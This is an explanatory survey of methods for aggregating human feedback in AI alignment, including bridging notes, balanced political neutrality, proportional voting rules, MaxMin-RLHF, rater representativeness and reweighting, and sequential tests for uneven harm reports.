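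Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn to write bland notes that offend nobody, or persuasive notes that are wrong. They suggest also rewarding drafts that try a new style or line of research. That might reduce blandness, but catching inaccurate notes requires a separate fact-check.

X has put part of this idea into practice. One of the Community Writer's two writing models is a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues say the training draws on what people previously found helpful, but they don't specify whether the reward is the note's own term. They evaluate the system as a whole, so their results don't show how much the training helped. Li and Bakker's writer did well with ordinary models and careful prompts, which suggests that training on ratings isn't essential for writing notes that both camps accept.

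### Maximum equal approval

A chatbot usually cannot wait for people to agree before it answers. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes "maximum equal approval" as a related standard for answers on controversial topics. The same percentage of people on each side should feel that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible.

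Stray rejects the alternative of training a model never to change anyone's mind. Such a model would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the facts might persuade someone.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a procedure. The procedure first discards any answer if another one raises approval on one side without lowering it on the other. From the rest, it chooses the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. In the running example, this leaves only y. Unlike Community Notes, the procedure has no threshold, so it always selects an answer. It also defines the sides separately for each issue, by asking people for their position, instead of assuming a single axis. The survey data support this choice, since views on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main liberal–conservative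 divide.

In a test of the standard on 20 political issues, 7,434 Americans rated answers to questions adapted from Reddit posts. Each issue had at least one answer with an approval score above 0.60 out of 1 from both sides. A "balanced" answer, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs, came closest to the standard on 60% of issues. Balanced answers averaged 0.68 on the conservative side and 0.69 on the liberal side, compared with 0.60 and 0.72 for GPT's default answers.

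People gave the balanced answer less than 10% lower approval on average than an answer that argued only for their own side. The drop was much larger in some cases, such as 26% among conservatives on abortion. The raters were judging single answers in a survey, so we can't tell from these results whether they would keep using a balanced chatbot when a partisan one was available.

Some critics doubt that the goal is attainable. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) offers eight ways to approximate neutrality instead, each with trade-offs. Others object to presenting both sides at all. One participant in the survey wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Stray and colleagues tested only policy questions that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They did so because they think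 any definition of neutrality has to deal with differences in values that nobody can resolve.

Insisting on equality can also be wasteful. Suppose one answer has approval of 0.62 and 0.61 from the two sides, and another has 0.60 and 0.85. Neither is better for both sides, so the procedure picks the first, which has 0.02 more approval from one side and 0.24 less from the other. In their data, Stray and colleagues found similar results with other measures of balance, so such cases may be uncommon.

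The standard also ignores how many people are on each side. A view held by 5% of the population has the same claim to approval as one held by 95%, which protects small minorities but gives fringe positions a lot of influence. Stray and colleagues note that a developer could instead make approval proportional to each side's size.

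## Fairness to groups across many decisions

Bridging works when some answer has support on both sides. Otherwise, somebody has to lose, but a developer who faces hundreds of these disagreements can decide how to share the losses among the groups.

### Four standards

Suppose a model can give four answers to a recurring question, and we know how much each group values each answer on a scale from 0 to 10.

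| Answer | Group 1 (55%) | Group 2 (45%) | Average per rater | Lower value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 5.95 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 5.20 | 3 | 21 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4 | 16 |
| D | 1 | 10 | 5.05 | 1 | 10 |

Option A has the highest total welfare, because group 1's large gain outweighs group 2's loss. Option C is best under maximin, the standard that favours the best outcome for the worst-off group. Option B has the highest Nash welfare, which is the product of the groups' utilities. Under Nash welfare, doubling one group's utility makes up for halving the other's, so a gain of a given size counts for more when it goes to a group that has little. B also wins if we multiply one utility per rater, which gives the larger group more influence.

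Proportionality over time requires a group's share of favourable decisions across a series of answers to roughly match its share of the population. If each group counts only its favourite answer as favourable, the model should give A in 11 of every 20 answers and D in the other 9. Group 1 then averages 5.95 and group 2 averages 5.05. Both do better than if the model always gave C, the answer meant to protect the worst-off.

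It therefore matters whether a developer applies a standard to each decision or to the whole series. Applied to a series of 20 decisions, maximin would select A and D ten times each. Nash welfare with one utility per rater would produce the same 11 to 9 split as proportionality, and only total welfare would still select A every time.

The standards also require different information. Total welfare and maximin require utilities that are comparable between groups, which pairwise comparisons do not supply. Nash welfare allows each group its own utility scale, but each scale needs a meaningful zero. Proportionality requires only a record of which answers each rater approves of.

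### Sharing out 20 decisions

Suppose the two groups disagree on each of 20 decisions, and each group approves only of its own favourite. Majority rule gives group 1 all 20 decisions. Sequential Phragmén divides them almost evenly. It adapts a method Edvard Phragmén proposed in the 1890s for Swedish parliamentary elections.

Each decision adds a load of 1, which is shared among the raters who approve of the winner. When the groups don't overlap, a win adds 1 divided by the group's fraction of the raters to that group's total, which is 1/0.55 = 1.82 for group 1 and 1/0.45 = 2.22 for group 2. The next decision goes to the group whose total would be lower after winning it.

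| Decision | Group 1's total if it wins | Group 2's total if it wins | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 2.22 | group 1 |
| 2 | 3.64 | 2.22 | group 2 |
| 3 | 3.64 | 4.44 | group 1 |
| 4 | 5.45 | 4.44 | group 2 |
| 9 | 9.09 | 11.11 | group 1 |
| 10 | 10.91 | 11.11 | group 1 |

The groups alternate wins until group 1 wins both the ninth and the tenth decision. After 18 decisions group 1 leads 10 to 8. One more win would bring either group's wins, divided by its share of raters, to exactly 20, so they are tied for the next decision. Each group wins one of the last two decisions, for a final count of 11 to 9. Weighting raters by accuracy has the opposite effect, because it reduces the minority's influence each time the minority loses.

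Group 2's nine wins don't depend on what the other raters want. Suppose it won only eight. Choosing its favourite would then never have raised its members' totals above (8 + 1)/0.45 = 20. The rule picks the lowest total, so no other rater's total could have gone above 20 when group 2 lost. The other 55% could therefore have accounted for at most 0.55 × 20 = 11 decisions, but group 2 would have lost 12.

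### Perpetual voting

*Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) introduced a general framework for such problems. Voters approve of one or more alternatives in each round, and the rule chooses a winner using the current votes and earlier decisions. The alternatives and the voters' opinions can change from round to round. In Lackner's example, five friends have dinner together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian, so a fair plan is to eat French food 60% of the time.

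Lackner proposes three requirements. *Simple proportionality* applies to cases like the dinners, where opinions never change and each voter approves of one option. *Bounded dry spells* means that no voter goes more than a certain number of rounds without approving of a winner. *Independence of uncontroversial decisions* means that adding a unanimous decision does not affect the others.

Of the eight rules Lackner examined, only Perpetual Consensus meets all three requirements. It gives every voter one unit of weight per round, then subtracts a total equal to the number of voters from the weights of those who approved of the winner. Its guarantee against long runs without approving of a winner is weak for large panels. With 5 voters, nobody goes 10 rounds without one, but with 100 voters the proven limit is 2,575 rounds.

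The requirement about uncontroversial decisions matters a great deal for AI feedback, because raters will agree on many prompts. Suppose every second decision is unanimous. Under sequential Phragmén, group 1 wins the first contested decision, which raises its members' load to 1.82. The load from the unanimous decision then falls more heavily on group 2, whose members had none, and everyone ends up at 2. Group 1 therefore wins the next contested decision as well. After 20 decisions, it has won all ten contested ones. Group 2 has approved of 10 of the 20 winners, which is more than 45%, so it has formally received its share. A developer could prevent this by applying the rule only to contested prompts, but would have to decide which prompts count as contested.

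Intuitive ways of compensating voters who lose can also fail. Lackner and Maly (2023), in *Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting*, prove that no rule satisfies even simple proportionality if it changes a voter's weight only when that voter loses. They also show that if a group's members vote identically and share no approved alternative with anyone else, sequential Phragmén guarantees the group at least its proportional share, rounded down. Perpetual Consensus instead guarantees that such a group never gets more than its share, rounded up.

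Both papers assume that the same voters take part throughout. In a feedback stream, a new rater who starts with a total of zero would have priority over raters whose totals have risen from earlier wins. Starting newcomers at the average total would reduce that advantage.

### What a rule can guarantee without knowing the future

Most groups agree on some questions and not on others. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) studies guarantees for such groups. Under proportional justified representation (PJR), if a group makes up a share α of the raters and agrees on some alternative in each of k decisions, at least one member must approve of the winner in at least α × k decisions, rounded down, though it can be a different member each time. For example, if a group makes up 45% of the raters and agrees on 10 of 20 decisions, at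 least four decisions must have a winner that some member approves of. Extended justified representation (EJR) is stricter because a single member must approve of that many winners.

| Rule | What it must know in advance | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | nothing | PJR |
| Method of Equal Shares | the number of decisions | EJR, but only for groups that agree every time |
| Proportional Approval Voting | every vote on every decision | EJR |

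The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter the same budget to spend on decisions they approve of. Proportional Approval Voting scores a whole series of decisions, counting a voter's first approved winner as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on. A developer can't use Proportional Approval Voting on a stream of feedback, because they have to act before all the votes are in. Chandak and colleagues cite a proof that no rule can guarantee extended justified representation (EJR) without seeing future votes.

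The difference between PJR and EJR can be large. In one example, six out of ten voters always approve of c. Four of the six also approve of a, and the other two also approve of b. Sequential Phragmén alternates between a and b, so each of the six approves of only half the winners, although they make up 60% of the voters. Three other voters approve of both a and b, so they approve of every winner.

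In simulations with clustered voters, picking the most approved alternative each time gave the highest average satisfaction but often left the least satisfied quarter of voters with almost nothing. Proportional rules did much better for that quarter. On ballots from US elections, Proportional Approval Voting spread satisfaction more evenly than the method the elections used and barely lowered the average.

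Chandak and colleagues' last experiment is the closest to AI training. It used the Moral Machine dataset, in which people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare. They trained a preference model for each of 197 countries and one combined model on equal samples from all of them. The combined model picked the option favoured by the most countries in 84% of rounds, while the proportional rules gave a more equal distribution. Because they deliberately chose dilemmas on which countries disagreed, the experiment shows how pooling can behave under strong disagreement but doesn't measure how common such disagreement is.

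### Rankings, and a single fixed model

Raters usually compare or rank AI answers without saying which ones they would accept. Hazon, Schmerler and Teh (2026) motivate *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* with a case in which raters rank several answers to each prompt and the developer selects one as a target for further training. To infer approval from a ranking, the developer has to choose a cutoff, such as the top answer or the top two.

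In the running example, the result depends on the cutoff. If raters approve only of their first choice, 20 similar prompts should produce x 11 times and y 9 times. If they approve of their top two, everyone approves of y, and sequential Phragmén picks it every time. Hazon and colleagues want a series that is proportional under every cutoff. Here that requires the 11 to 9 split, even if all the raters would have been content with y every time.

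Their results limit what a developer can promise. With rankings, no rule can guarantee any version of EJR. For groups that agree every time, a rule given only the number of rounds in advance can guarantee PJR, even if the cutoff changes between rounds. If each rater may have a different cutoff, no rule can guarantee PJR exactly. Letting raters take turns deciding comes as close as any rule can in the worst case. But in Chandak and colleagues' simulations, taking turns produced the lowest average satisfaction, probably because it ignores compromises.

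A developer may also want a fixed scoring rule instead of one that keeps track of past winners. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) ask in *The End Justifies the Mean* whether such a rule can be proportional. In their model, each voter scores items by a weighted sum of features. Averaging the voters' weights can shut out a minority completely. If 55% put a weight of +1 on length and 45% put −1, the average is +0.1, so the rule ranks every pair of answers as the majority would.

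Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, which treats each voter's weights as a direction and minimises the average squared angle to all voters. In this example the two groups point in opposite directions, 180° apart, and the angular mean lies 81° from the majority and 99° from the minority. If items are spread evenly in all directions, the resulting rankings agree with the majority on 55% of pairs and with the minority on 45%. They prove that each group gets at least its share when items are spread this way.

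This is a weak standard for minorities. A random ranking agrees with anyone on half of all pairs, so coin flips would give a group of 45% more than the standard requires. The rule in the example depends mostly on features that neither group cares about. In tests on three real datasets, voters were similar enough that every rule met the standard. The angular mean clearly beat the average only after Baharav and colleagues selected data with more disagreement, and a rule that could adjust to each batch did better still.

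### Training for the worst-off group

Work on language models has paid more attention to maximin. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues train a separate reward model for each group, then adjust the policy to raise whichever group's score is lowest. In a small early experiment, the majority wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and the minority wanted short ones. The trained model wrote short, positive reviews. The two wishes were compatible, so the experiment didn't test what happens when one group's gain is the other's loss.

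The method also has to compare scores between groups. Adding 5 to all of one group's Bradley–Terry scores doesn't change the group's predicted choices, but it makes the group look better off. Which group counts as worst-off can therefore depend on where the developer sets the zero point of each group's scores.

Another weakness, identified in *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025), is that a small group supplies few comparisons, so its reward model is inaccurate and the policy optimises for the wrong thing. The chance error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If a group contributes 100 of a dataset's 10,000 comparisons, its reward model has about ten times the chance error of one trained on the full dataset.

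In their remedy, a shared layer learns from all the comparisons which traits of an answer matter to people. Each group's own data then only has to determine a small set of weights on those traits. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on film reviews and on school mathematics problems, where the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted detailed, Socratic ones. The table gives the minority's average score.

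| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Training on the minority's true preferences gave 0.81 on reviews and about 0.42 on maths, so both methods fall well short. The reviews fit the diagnosis, since MaxMin-RLHF improves steadily as the minority grows. The maths results fit it less well, because MaxMin-RLHF does worse at 5% than at 1%, SharedRep-RLHF gets slightly worse as the minority supplies more data, and MaxMin-RLHF is ahead from 15% upwards. The models were small, and the ratings came from formulas rather than people. Mukherjee and colleagues also gave the groups a shared preference that SharedRep-RLHF was designed to exploit. The results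 support sharing data between groups when one is very small, but don't show how much real groups have in common.

Training directly on the lowest group score may not be the best way to raise it. *APPA* (2026) reports that, in tests on survey questions from several countries, training on the minimum group reward left the worst-served group with a lower score than a method that adapts the groups' weights during training.

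Wojtowicz and colleagues place MaxMin-RLHF alongside a 2024 proposal by Chanwoo Park and colleagues, which gives developers other ways to combine feedback. They can add up the groups' rewards or use leximin, which helps the worst-off group first, then the next worst-off, and so on. A third option combines the raters' reported probabilities without estimating rewards.

### A minority that wants dangerous answers

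Suppose 5% of raters want the model to explain how to poison a water supply, and everyone else wants it to refuse. Sequential Phragmén gives the 5% one win over 20 such decisions and 50 wins over 1,000. One dangerous answer could do more harm than all the refusals prevent, and most of the potential victims are not raters.

One reply is that proportionality was never meant for such cases. Lackner exempts high-stakes political decisions, particularly where some opinions are extremist and harmful to society. Lackner and Maly recommend these rules where "no extreme views are present in the electorate". That condition is reasonable for a dinner club, but the developers of a public chatbot can't choose its users so carefully.

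A developer could instead remove dangerous answers before anyone votes, which sets limits that no vote can override. This is compatible with PJR, which gives a group a claim only in rounds where its members agree on an available answer. But the developer has to decide whether losing those answers gives the group more influence over later decisions. Suppose the 5% lose their preferred answer in 100 decisions, and each refusal is added only to the other raters' running totals. Under sequential Phragmén, the 5% would then win the next five contested decisions, on any subject. If the developer doesn't want to compensate people for losing dangerous answers, it should leave those decisions out of the running totals.

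Another option is to count the harm to outsiders as a loss of welfare. That explains why the poison request differs from a taste for long answers. But raters' comparisons contain no information about outsiders' losses, so someone has to estimate them.

The main objection to fixed limits is that they return power to whoever writes them. A majority might ban advice on safer drug use as dangerous, while a minority wants it because it saves lives. A limit that names specific harms to other people is harder to misuse in this way than a general ban on harmful answers. Fixed limits still seem necessary, because no rule for dividing decisions by group size accounts for how much damage one decision can do.

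### Who defines the groups

MaxMin-RLHF and SharedRep-RLHF need either a group label for each rater or an algorithm that sorts raters into clusters. The grouping can determine the result. If a developer groups raters by country, a minority that exists in every country may never appear as the worst-off group. Finer groups catch more minorities but have less data each, which is the problem Mukherjee and colleagues set out to solve. If every rater is a separate group, maximin optimises for whichever rater is hardest to satisfy.

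*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) allows groups to overlap, so one rater can count as young, rural and a nurse at the same time. Its method limits the distortion for every group on a list, which someone still has to write. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 10 groups to 1,000 roughly triples it. But the data needed is also inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

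PJR doesn't require a list of groups, because it applies to every set of raters who agree. This is a strong reason to prefer it where developers can use it. But it counts only the people in the rater pool, so a group that makes up 10% of users but 2% of raters has a claim to only 2% of the decisions.

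## Whose feedback is collected, and how to correct for it

The make-up of the rater pool can decide the result. In the running example, group 1 makes up 55% of the users. If it made up 80% of the raters, x would have a Borda score of 0.8 and y a score of 0.6, so pooling would pick x instead of y. Under sequential Phragmén, group 1 would get 16 of every 20 contested decisions instead of 11.

### Those affected, those who use the system and those who rate it

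An AI system affects many people who never use it, such as a tenant whose landlord uses a chatbot to screen applications. The raters are usually a small and unusual part of its users, or people the developer hired who may not use the system at all.

Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, reports on a workshop about public feedback on AI and describes three sources: users, people recruited for a study or poll, and people who come forward with a report. Records of real use show what people do with a system, but not why they turned to it or what happened afterwards. Researchers who recruit participants can ask about both, but in a more artificial setting. Pay also affects who takes part. Dai notes that a typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that workshop attendees were unsure how this affects who volunteers.

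At the workshop, Emma Pierson of the University of California, Berkeley, presented polls in which AI experts and users of Anthropic's Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A developer that collects feedback only from its own users will therefore hear from people who like AI more than the public does.

Whose feedback should count depends on the decision. Users seem the right people to ask about the length of an answer. But tenants have at least as strong a claim as users to be asked how readily a model should help landlords draft eviction notices.

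### How much the choice of raters matters

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains feedback from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, recruited in late 2023. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked each person for two conversations on any subject, two about their values and two on something controversial. The participants included samples from the United Kingdom and the United States that roughly matched each country's census.

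The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is probably chance, because random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings. The ranking also depended on the subject. One model did well in controversial conversations and poorly in those where people could talk about anything, while another did the reverse.

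Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that suited people less well. In the US sample, a panel of 100 men served the population worse than a panel of 100 drawn from everyone. A panel of 100 white participants served the population slightly better on average than a representative panel, but left non-white participants worse off. Even when the best single model was chosen, participants who saw its answer beside those of three other models picked at random rated it highest only 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

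*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports a later and much larger collection, but it covers only the United States and the United Kingdom. The study had 23,404 people compare 28 models in conversations of at least three turns, and recruited them from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

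Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so a shift of one or two places may mean little. The differences by age are harder to dismiss. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best, but not among young Americans. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which recruits study participants and so benefits if developers worry about whom they recruit. They have published the data, so others can check the result.

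Developers have run broad consultations too. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers to prompts on sensitive subjects. They also rated criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10 to show how strongly they felt. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. The participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed the Model Spec in response to some of them and rejected or postponed other changes.

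The 80% figure should be interpreted cautiously because participants had to be able to read English, about a third of them lived in the United States, and OpenAI chose the prompts. The figure is also an average, so one group could have agreed much less often.

### Answers that nobody offers

A diverse pool of raters does not help much if the answers they compare are all alike. Suppose the model in the running example wrote only y and z. Every rater would choose y, and the records would show perfect agreement, although 55% of them would have preferred x.

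*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) shows that something similar happens in practice. For the study, the polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples matched to each country's population on traits such as age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. Three were designed to reflect different values, and the fourth was a model's ordinary answer. For example, one reply to someone who mentions a loss might appeal to their faith, while another might offer only secular comfort.

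One study placed people on two scales from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from valuing economic and physical security to valuing self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all of their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people had preferences within the range the models covered. The other 59% did not necessarily dislike the models' answers, since most people were near the middle of both scales and many may have fallen only just outside the range.

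The narrow range makes people's values hard to learn. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer with traditional values. Asking the model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. They then trained models towards each of the four kinds of values. Models trained on the ordinary answers beat the originals about as often as chance, while those trained on the more varied answers won about 70–90% of the time. An AI judge picked the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows that variety makes a preference learnable, but it didn't test whether people would like the retrained models better.

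Community Alignment, a public dataset built with the same technique, contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The dataset includes subsets, totalling 2,215 annotators, that match each country's population on age, gender and ethnicity. Each comparison is linked to its annotator, and the median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single prompt. Annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, far more than the academic rate that worried participants in Dai's workshop.

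Another approach uses survey respondents whom social scientists have already sampled carefully. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in a large international survey of values. AI models turned their answers into about 500,000 invented prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. Training a Llama model on one country's comparisons brought it closer to that country's profile in a separate study of national cultures. Its errors were up to 27.7% lower than those of strong alternatives.

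This reaches people who would never sign up to rate chatbots, but none of the respondents saw the replies they supposedly prefer. Someone who thinks obedience is important in children may not want a chatbot to recommend it. Agarwal and colleagues asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which replies were more typical of their country's values, and they favoured the trained models' replies. Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia or Zimbabwe to repeat the test there, which is the gap in coverage the dataset is meant to fill.

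### Reweighting the raters

A developer who knows that the pool is lopsided can count some raters more heavily than others. The usual weight is

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the raters

Suppose 800 of 1,000 raters belong to group 1 and 200 to group 2, but group 1 should make up 55% of the total. Each rater in group 1 gets a weight of 0.55/0.80 = 0.6875, and each rater in group 2 gets 0.45/0.20 = 2.25. The groups now count as 550 and 450 raters. To train a reward model, the developer multiplies each comparison's loss by its rater's weight. If the raters in each group judge alike, pooling picks y again.

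The correction has a cost, because the result now leans heavily on 200 people. The effective sample size measures this loss of precision:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.6875² + 200 × 2.25²) ≈ 719

If opinion on a question is unrelated to group, the weighted result is about as precise as one from 719 equally weighted raters. The margin of error on an even split grows from 3.1 to 3.7 percentage points. If group 2 supplied only 50 of the 1,000 raters, each of them would need a weight of 9, and the effective sample size would fall to about 229. Recruiting more people from a group with few raters is therefore better than relying on large weights.

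The formula assumes that each rater contributes the same number of comparisons. If a few people supply most of them, as happened at Anthropic in 2022, the developer should first divide each rater's weight by the number of comparisons they made. Otherwise, the busiest raters will dominate their groups.

When feedback arrives over time, the developer has to recalculate the weights as the pool of raters changes. If support for x over y falls between two batches only because group 1 has shrunk from 55% to 40% of the raters, weighting both batches to the same target gives 55% each time. The developer can then tell that the mix of raters changed, rather than their opinions.

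Weighting on several traits at once is harder, since some combinations of age, ethnicity and politics will have very few raters. Petrova and colleagues handle this with a statistical model fitted to all the comparisons together. It gives each AI model one general score, then adjusts that score for each age group, ethnic group and political group. They then combine the adjusted scores in census proportions. This makes good use of small groups, but it assumes that the adjustments for different traits can be added together. If young conservatives have preferences that neither young people nor conservatives share in general, the adjusted scores won't reflect them.

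Someone also has to choose which population the weights should match. Suppose group 1 is 55% of users but 70% of the people affected by the model's answers. Weighting the feedback to match users makes y the Borda winner, while weighting it to match everyone affected makes x the winner. Census figures describe a country's residents, who may differ from both populations.

### What weights cannot repair

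Weights correct only for traits the developer has measured. Suppose half the users of every age prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, but those who prefer long answers are twice as likely to volunteer as raters. Then about 67% of the raters at every age will prefer long answers. Weighting by age would not bring this figure closer to the true 50%, and neither would recruiting more raters, although the estimate would look more precise.

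Feedback that people volunteer, such as thumbs ratings in ChatGPT, is especially likely to be unrepresentative because people's opinions may affect whether they respond. Matching a paid panel to the census reduces this risk but does not remove it, since people who join panels may differ from those who don't in ways the census doesn't record. A developer can check for bias by choosing a small random sample of users who haven't given feedback, paying them well to rate some answers, and estimating how much their ratings differ from the volunteered ones.

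Reweighting cannot correct for the absence of a group that has no raters. PRISM included only people who spoke English, so no reweighting of its data can represent those who don't. Agarwal and colleagues report that more than 65% of its participants were white and over 40% came from the United States or the United Kingdom.

### Unequal harm in volunteered reports

Reports of harm are an extreme case of self-selection, since nearly everyone who files one is dissatisfied. They can still be useful if the developer compares the people who report with the people who use the system. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) develops a method for making this comparison as reports arrive.

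The method starts with a list of groups, which can overlap, such as women and women under 30. It requires each group's share of all the people who deal with the system, and tests whether the group's share of the reports is more than β times as large. If a group makes up 20% of users but 35% of reports, it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

Over-representation alone does not prove greater harm, because some groups may report more readily. Dai and colleagues therefore compare the number of reports per case of harm in the group with the number in the whole population. Mistaken reports count too, so a group that files many of them has a higher ratio. By Bayes' rule,

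relative risk = over-representation / relative reporting rate

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate, and the relative reporting rate is the group's reports per case of harm divided by the average. If a group is over-represented by at least 1.75 and files at most 25% more reports per case than average, its relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4. Its members suffer the harm at least 40% more often than people in general.

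The 25% limit is an assumption that the reports cannot confirm. If the group filed 75% more reports per case, the same over-representation would be consistent with no extra harm. Missing real harm is just as serious an error. If a group suffers harm twice as often as average but reports its cases half as often, it will have an ordinary share of the reports and the test will not flag it. This could easily happen with people who don't know that they can report or who doubt that it will do any good.

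### Checking after every report

A developer would want to check for over-representation whenever a new report arrives, so as to act early, but repeated checks make false alarms more likely with ordinary significance tests. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the developer looks at the data once, at a time fixed in advance. With ten equally spaced looks, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking forever is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

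Dai and colleagues offer two kinds of test that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the developer looks. The first is a sequential Z-test. It counts the reports from a group and raises an alarm if the count exceeds the number expected at the tested level by a wide enough margin. After t reports, the margin is

C × √(2.07 × t × ln(number of groups × (2 + log₂ t)² / α))

where α is the permitted risk of a false alarm across all the groups. Random variation in a count grows roughly in proportion to √t. The margin grows slightly faster, by enough that the count will probably never cross it by chance alone. With C = ½ the guarantee is exact. A smaller value of C, based on the group's expected share, gives quicker alarms, but the guarantee then holds only approximately, and the developer has to set a minimum number of reports before the test can stop.

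The second test treats evidence as winnings in a betting game. The tester starts with 1 unit of money and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from the group. The odds are set so that the tester can expect to profit only if the group's share of reports exceeds the tested level. If it doesn't, the chance that the money ever reaches 10 units is at most 1 in 10, by Ville's inequality. A tester who accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm can therefore raise the alarm at 10 units. To keep the same overall risk across 29 groups, the threshold for each group rises to 290 units.

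Suppose a group makes up 20% of users, and the test checks whether it files more than 30% of reports, which is 1.5 times its share of users. With the largest bet allowed, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.7, and a report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.7. If the group's true share of reports is 30%, the average multiplier is 0.3 × 1.7 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 1, so the tester gains nothing on average. If the true share is 50%, the money grows by about 9% per report. It would typically reach 10, the threshold for checking one group, after about 27 reports, and 290, the threshold for checking 29 groups, after about 65. Checking 29 groups therefore takes between two and three times as many reports as checking one. The exact Z-test would need roughly 130 reports in the same case. In practice the method adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive, because the tester doesn't know the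 true share in advance.

### Vaccine and mortgage data

Dai and colleagues tried the tests on two datasets in which the answer was already known. Neither concerns a language model.

The first consists of reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. Later studies established that young men were at particular risk. Dai and colleagues ran the tests on the 2021 reports in their original order, with 29 groups defined by age and sex and α set at 10%. The table gives the number of reports before each alarm when they tested for over-representation by a factor of 2.

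| Test | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Z-test | 34 (22 February) | 256 (10 May) |
| Exact Z-test | 69 (28 March) | 530 (30 May) |
| Betting test | 61 (23 March) | 241 (8 May) |

Regulators did not authorise vaccines for children aged 12 to 15 until May, which partly explains why the alarm for boys came later. With a factor of 3, the betting test needed 80 reports for the men and 302 for the boys.

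These numbers are small for such an important finding, but the trial had the benefit of hindsight. Dai and colleagues searched only for reports that mentioned myocarditis, whereas in early 2021 someone would first have had to suspect myocarditis. The factor of 2 also depends on the assumption that no group files mistaken reports at more than twice the population's overall reporting rate. Even if that is true, an alarm at this level means only that the group has some real cases, not how many.

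The second dataset covers US mortgage applications to three large lenders in 2019. The harm here is being refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No reports existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated them in three ways. In the first, refused applicants were more likely to report if their finances were healthy. In the second, every refused applicant reported. In the third, applicants in financial trouble were the most likely to report, so most reports did not involve this harm. The table shows how many reports the betting test needed on average to flag the first of 115 groups.

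| Over-representation tested | Healthy finances report most | Everyone refused reports | Poor finances report most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

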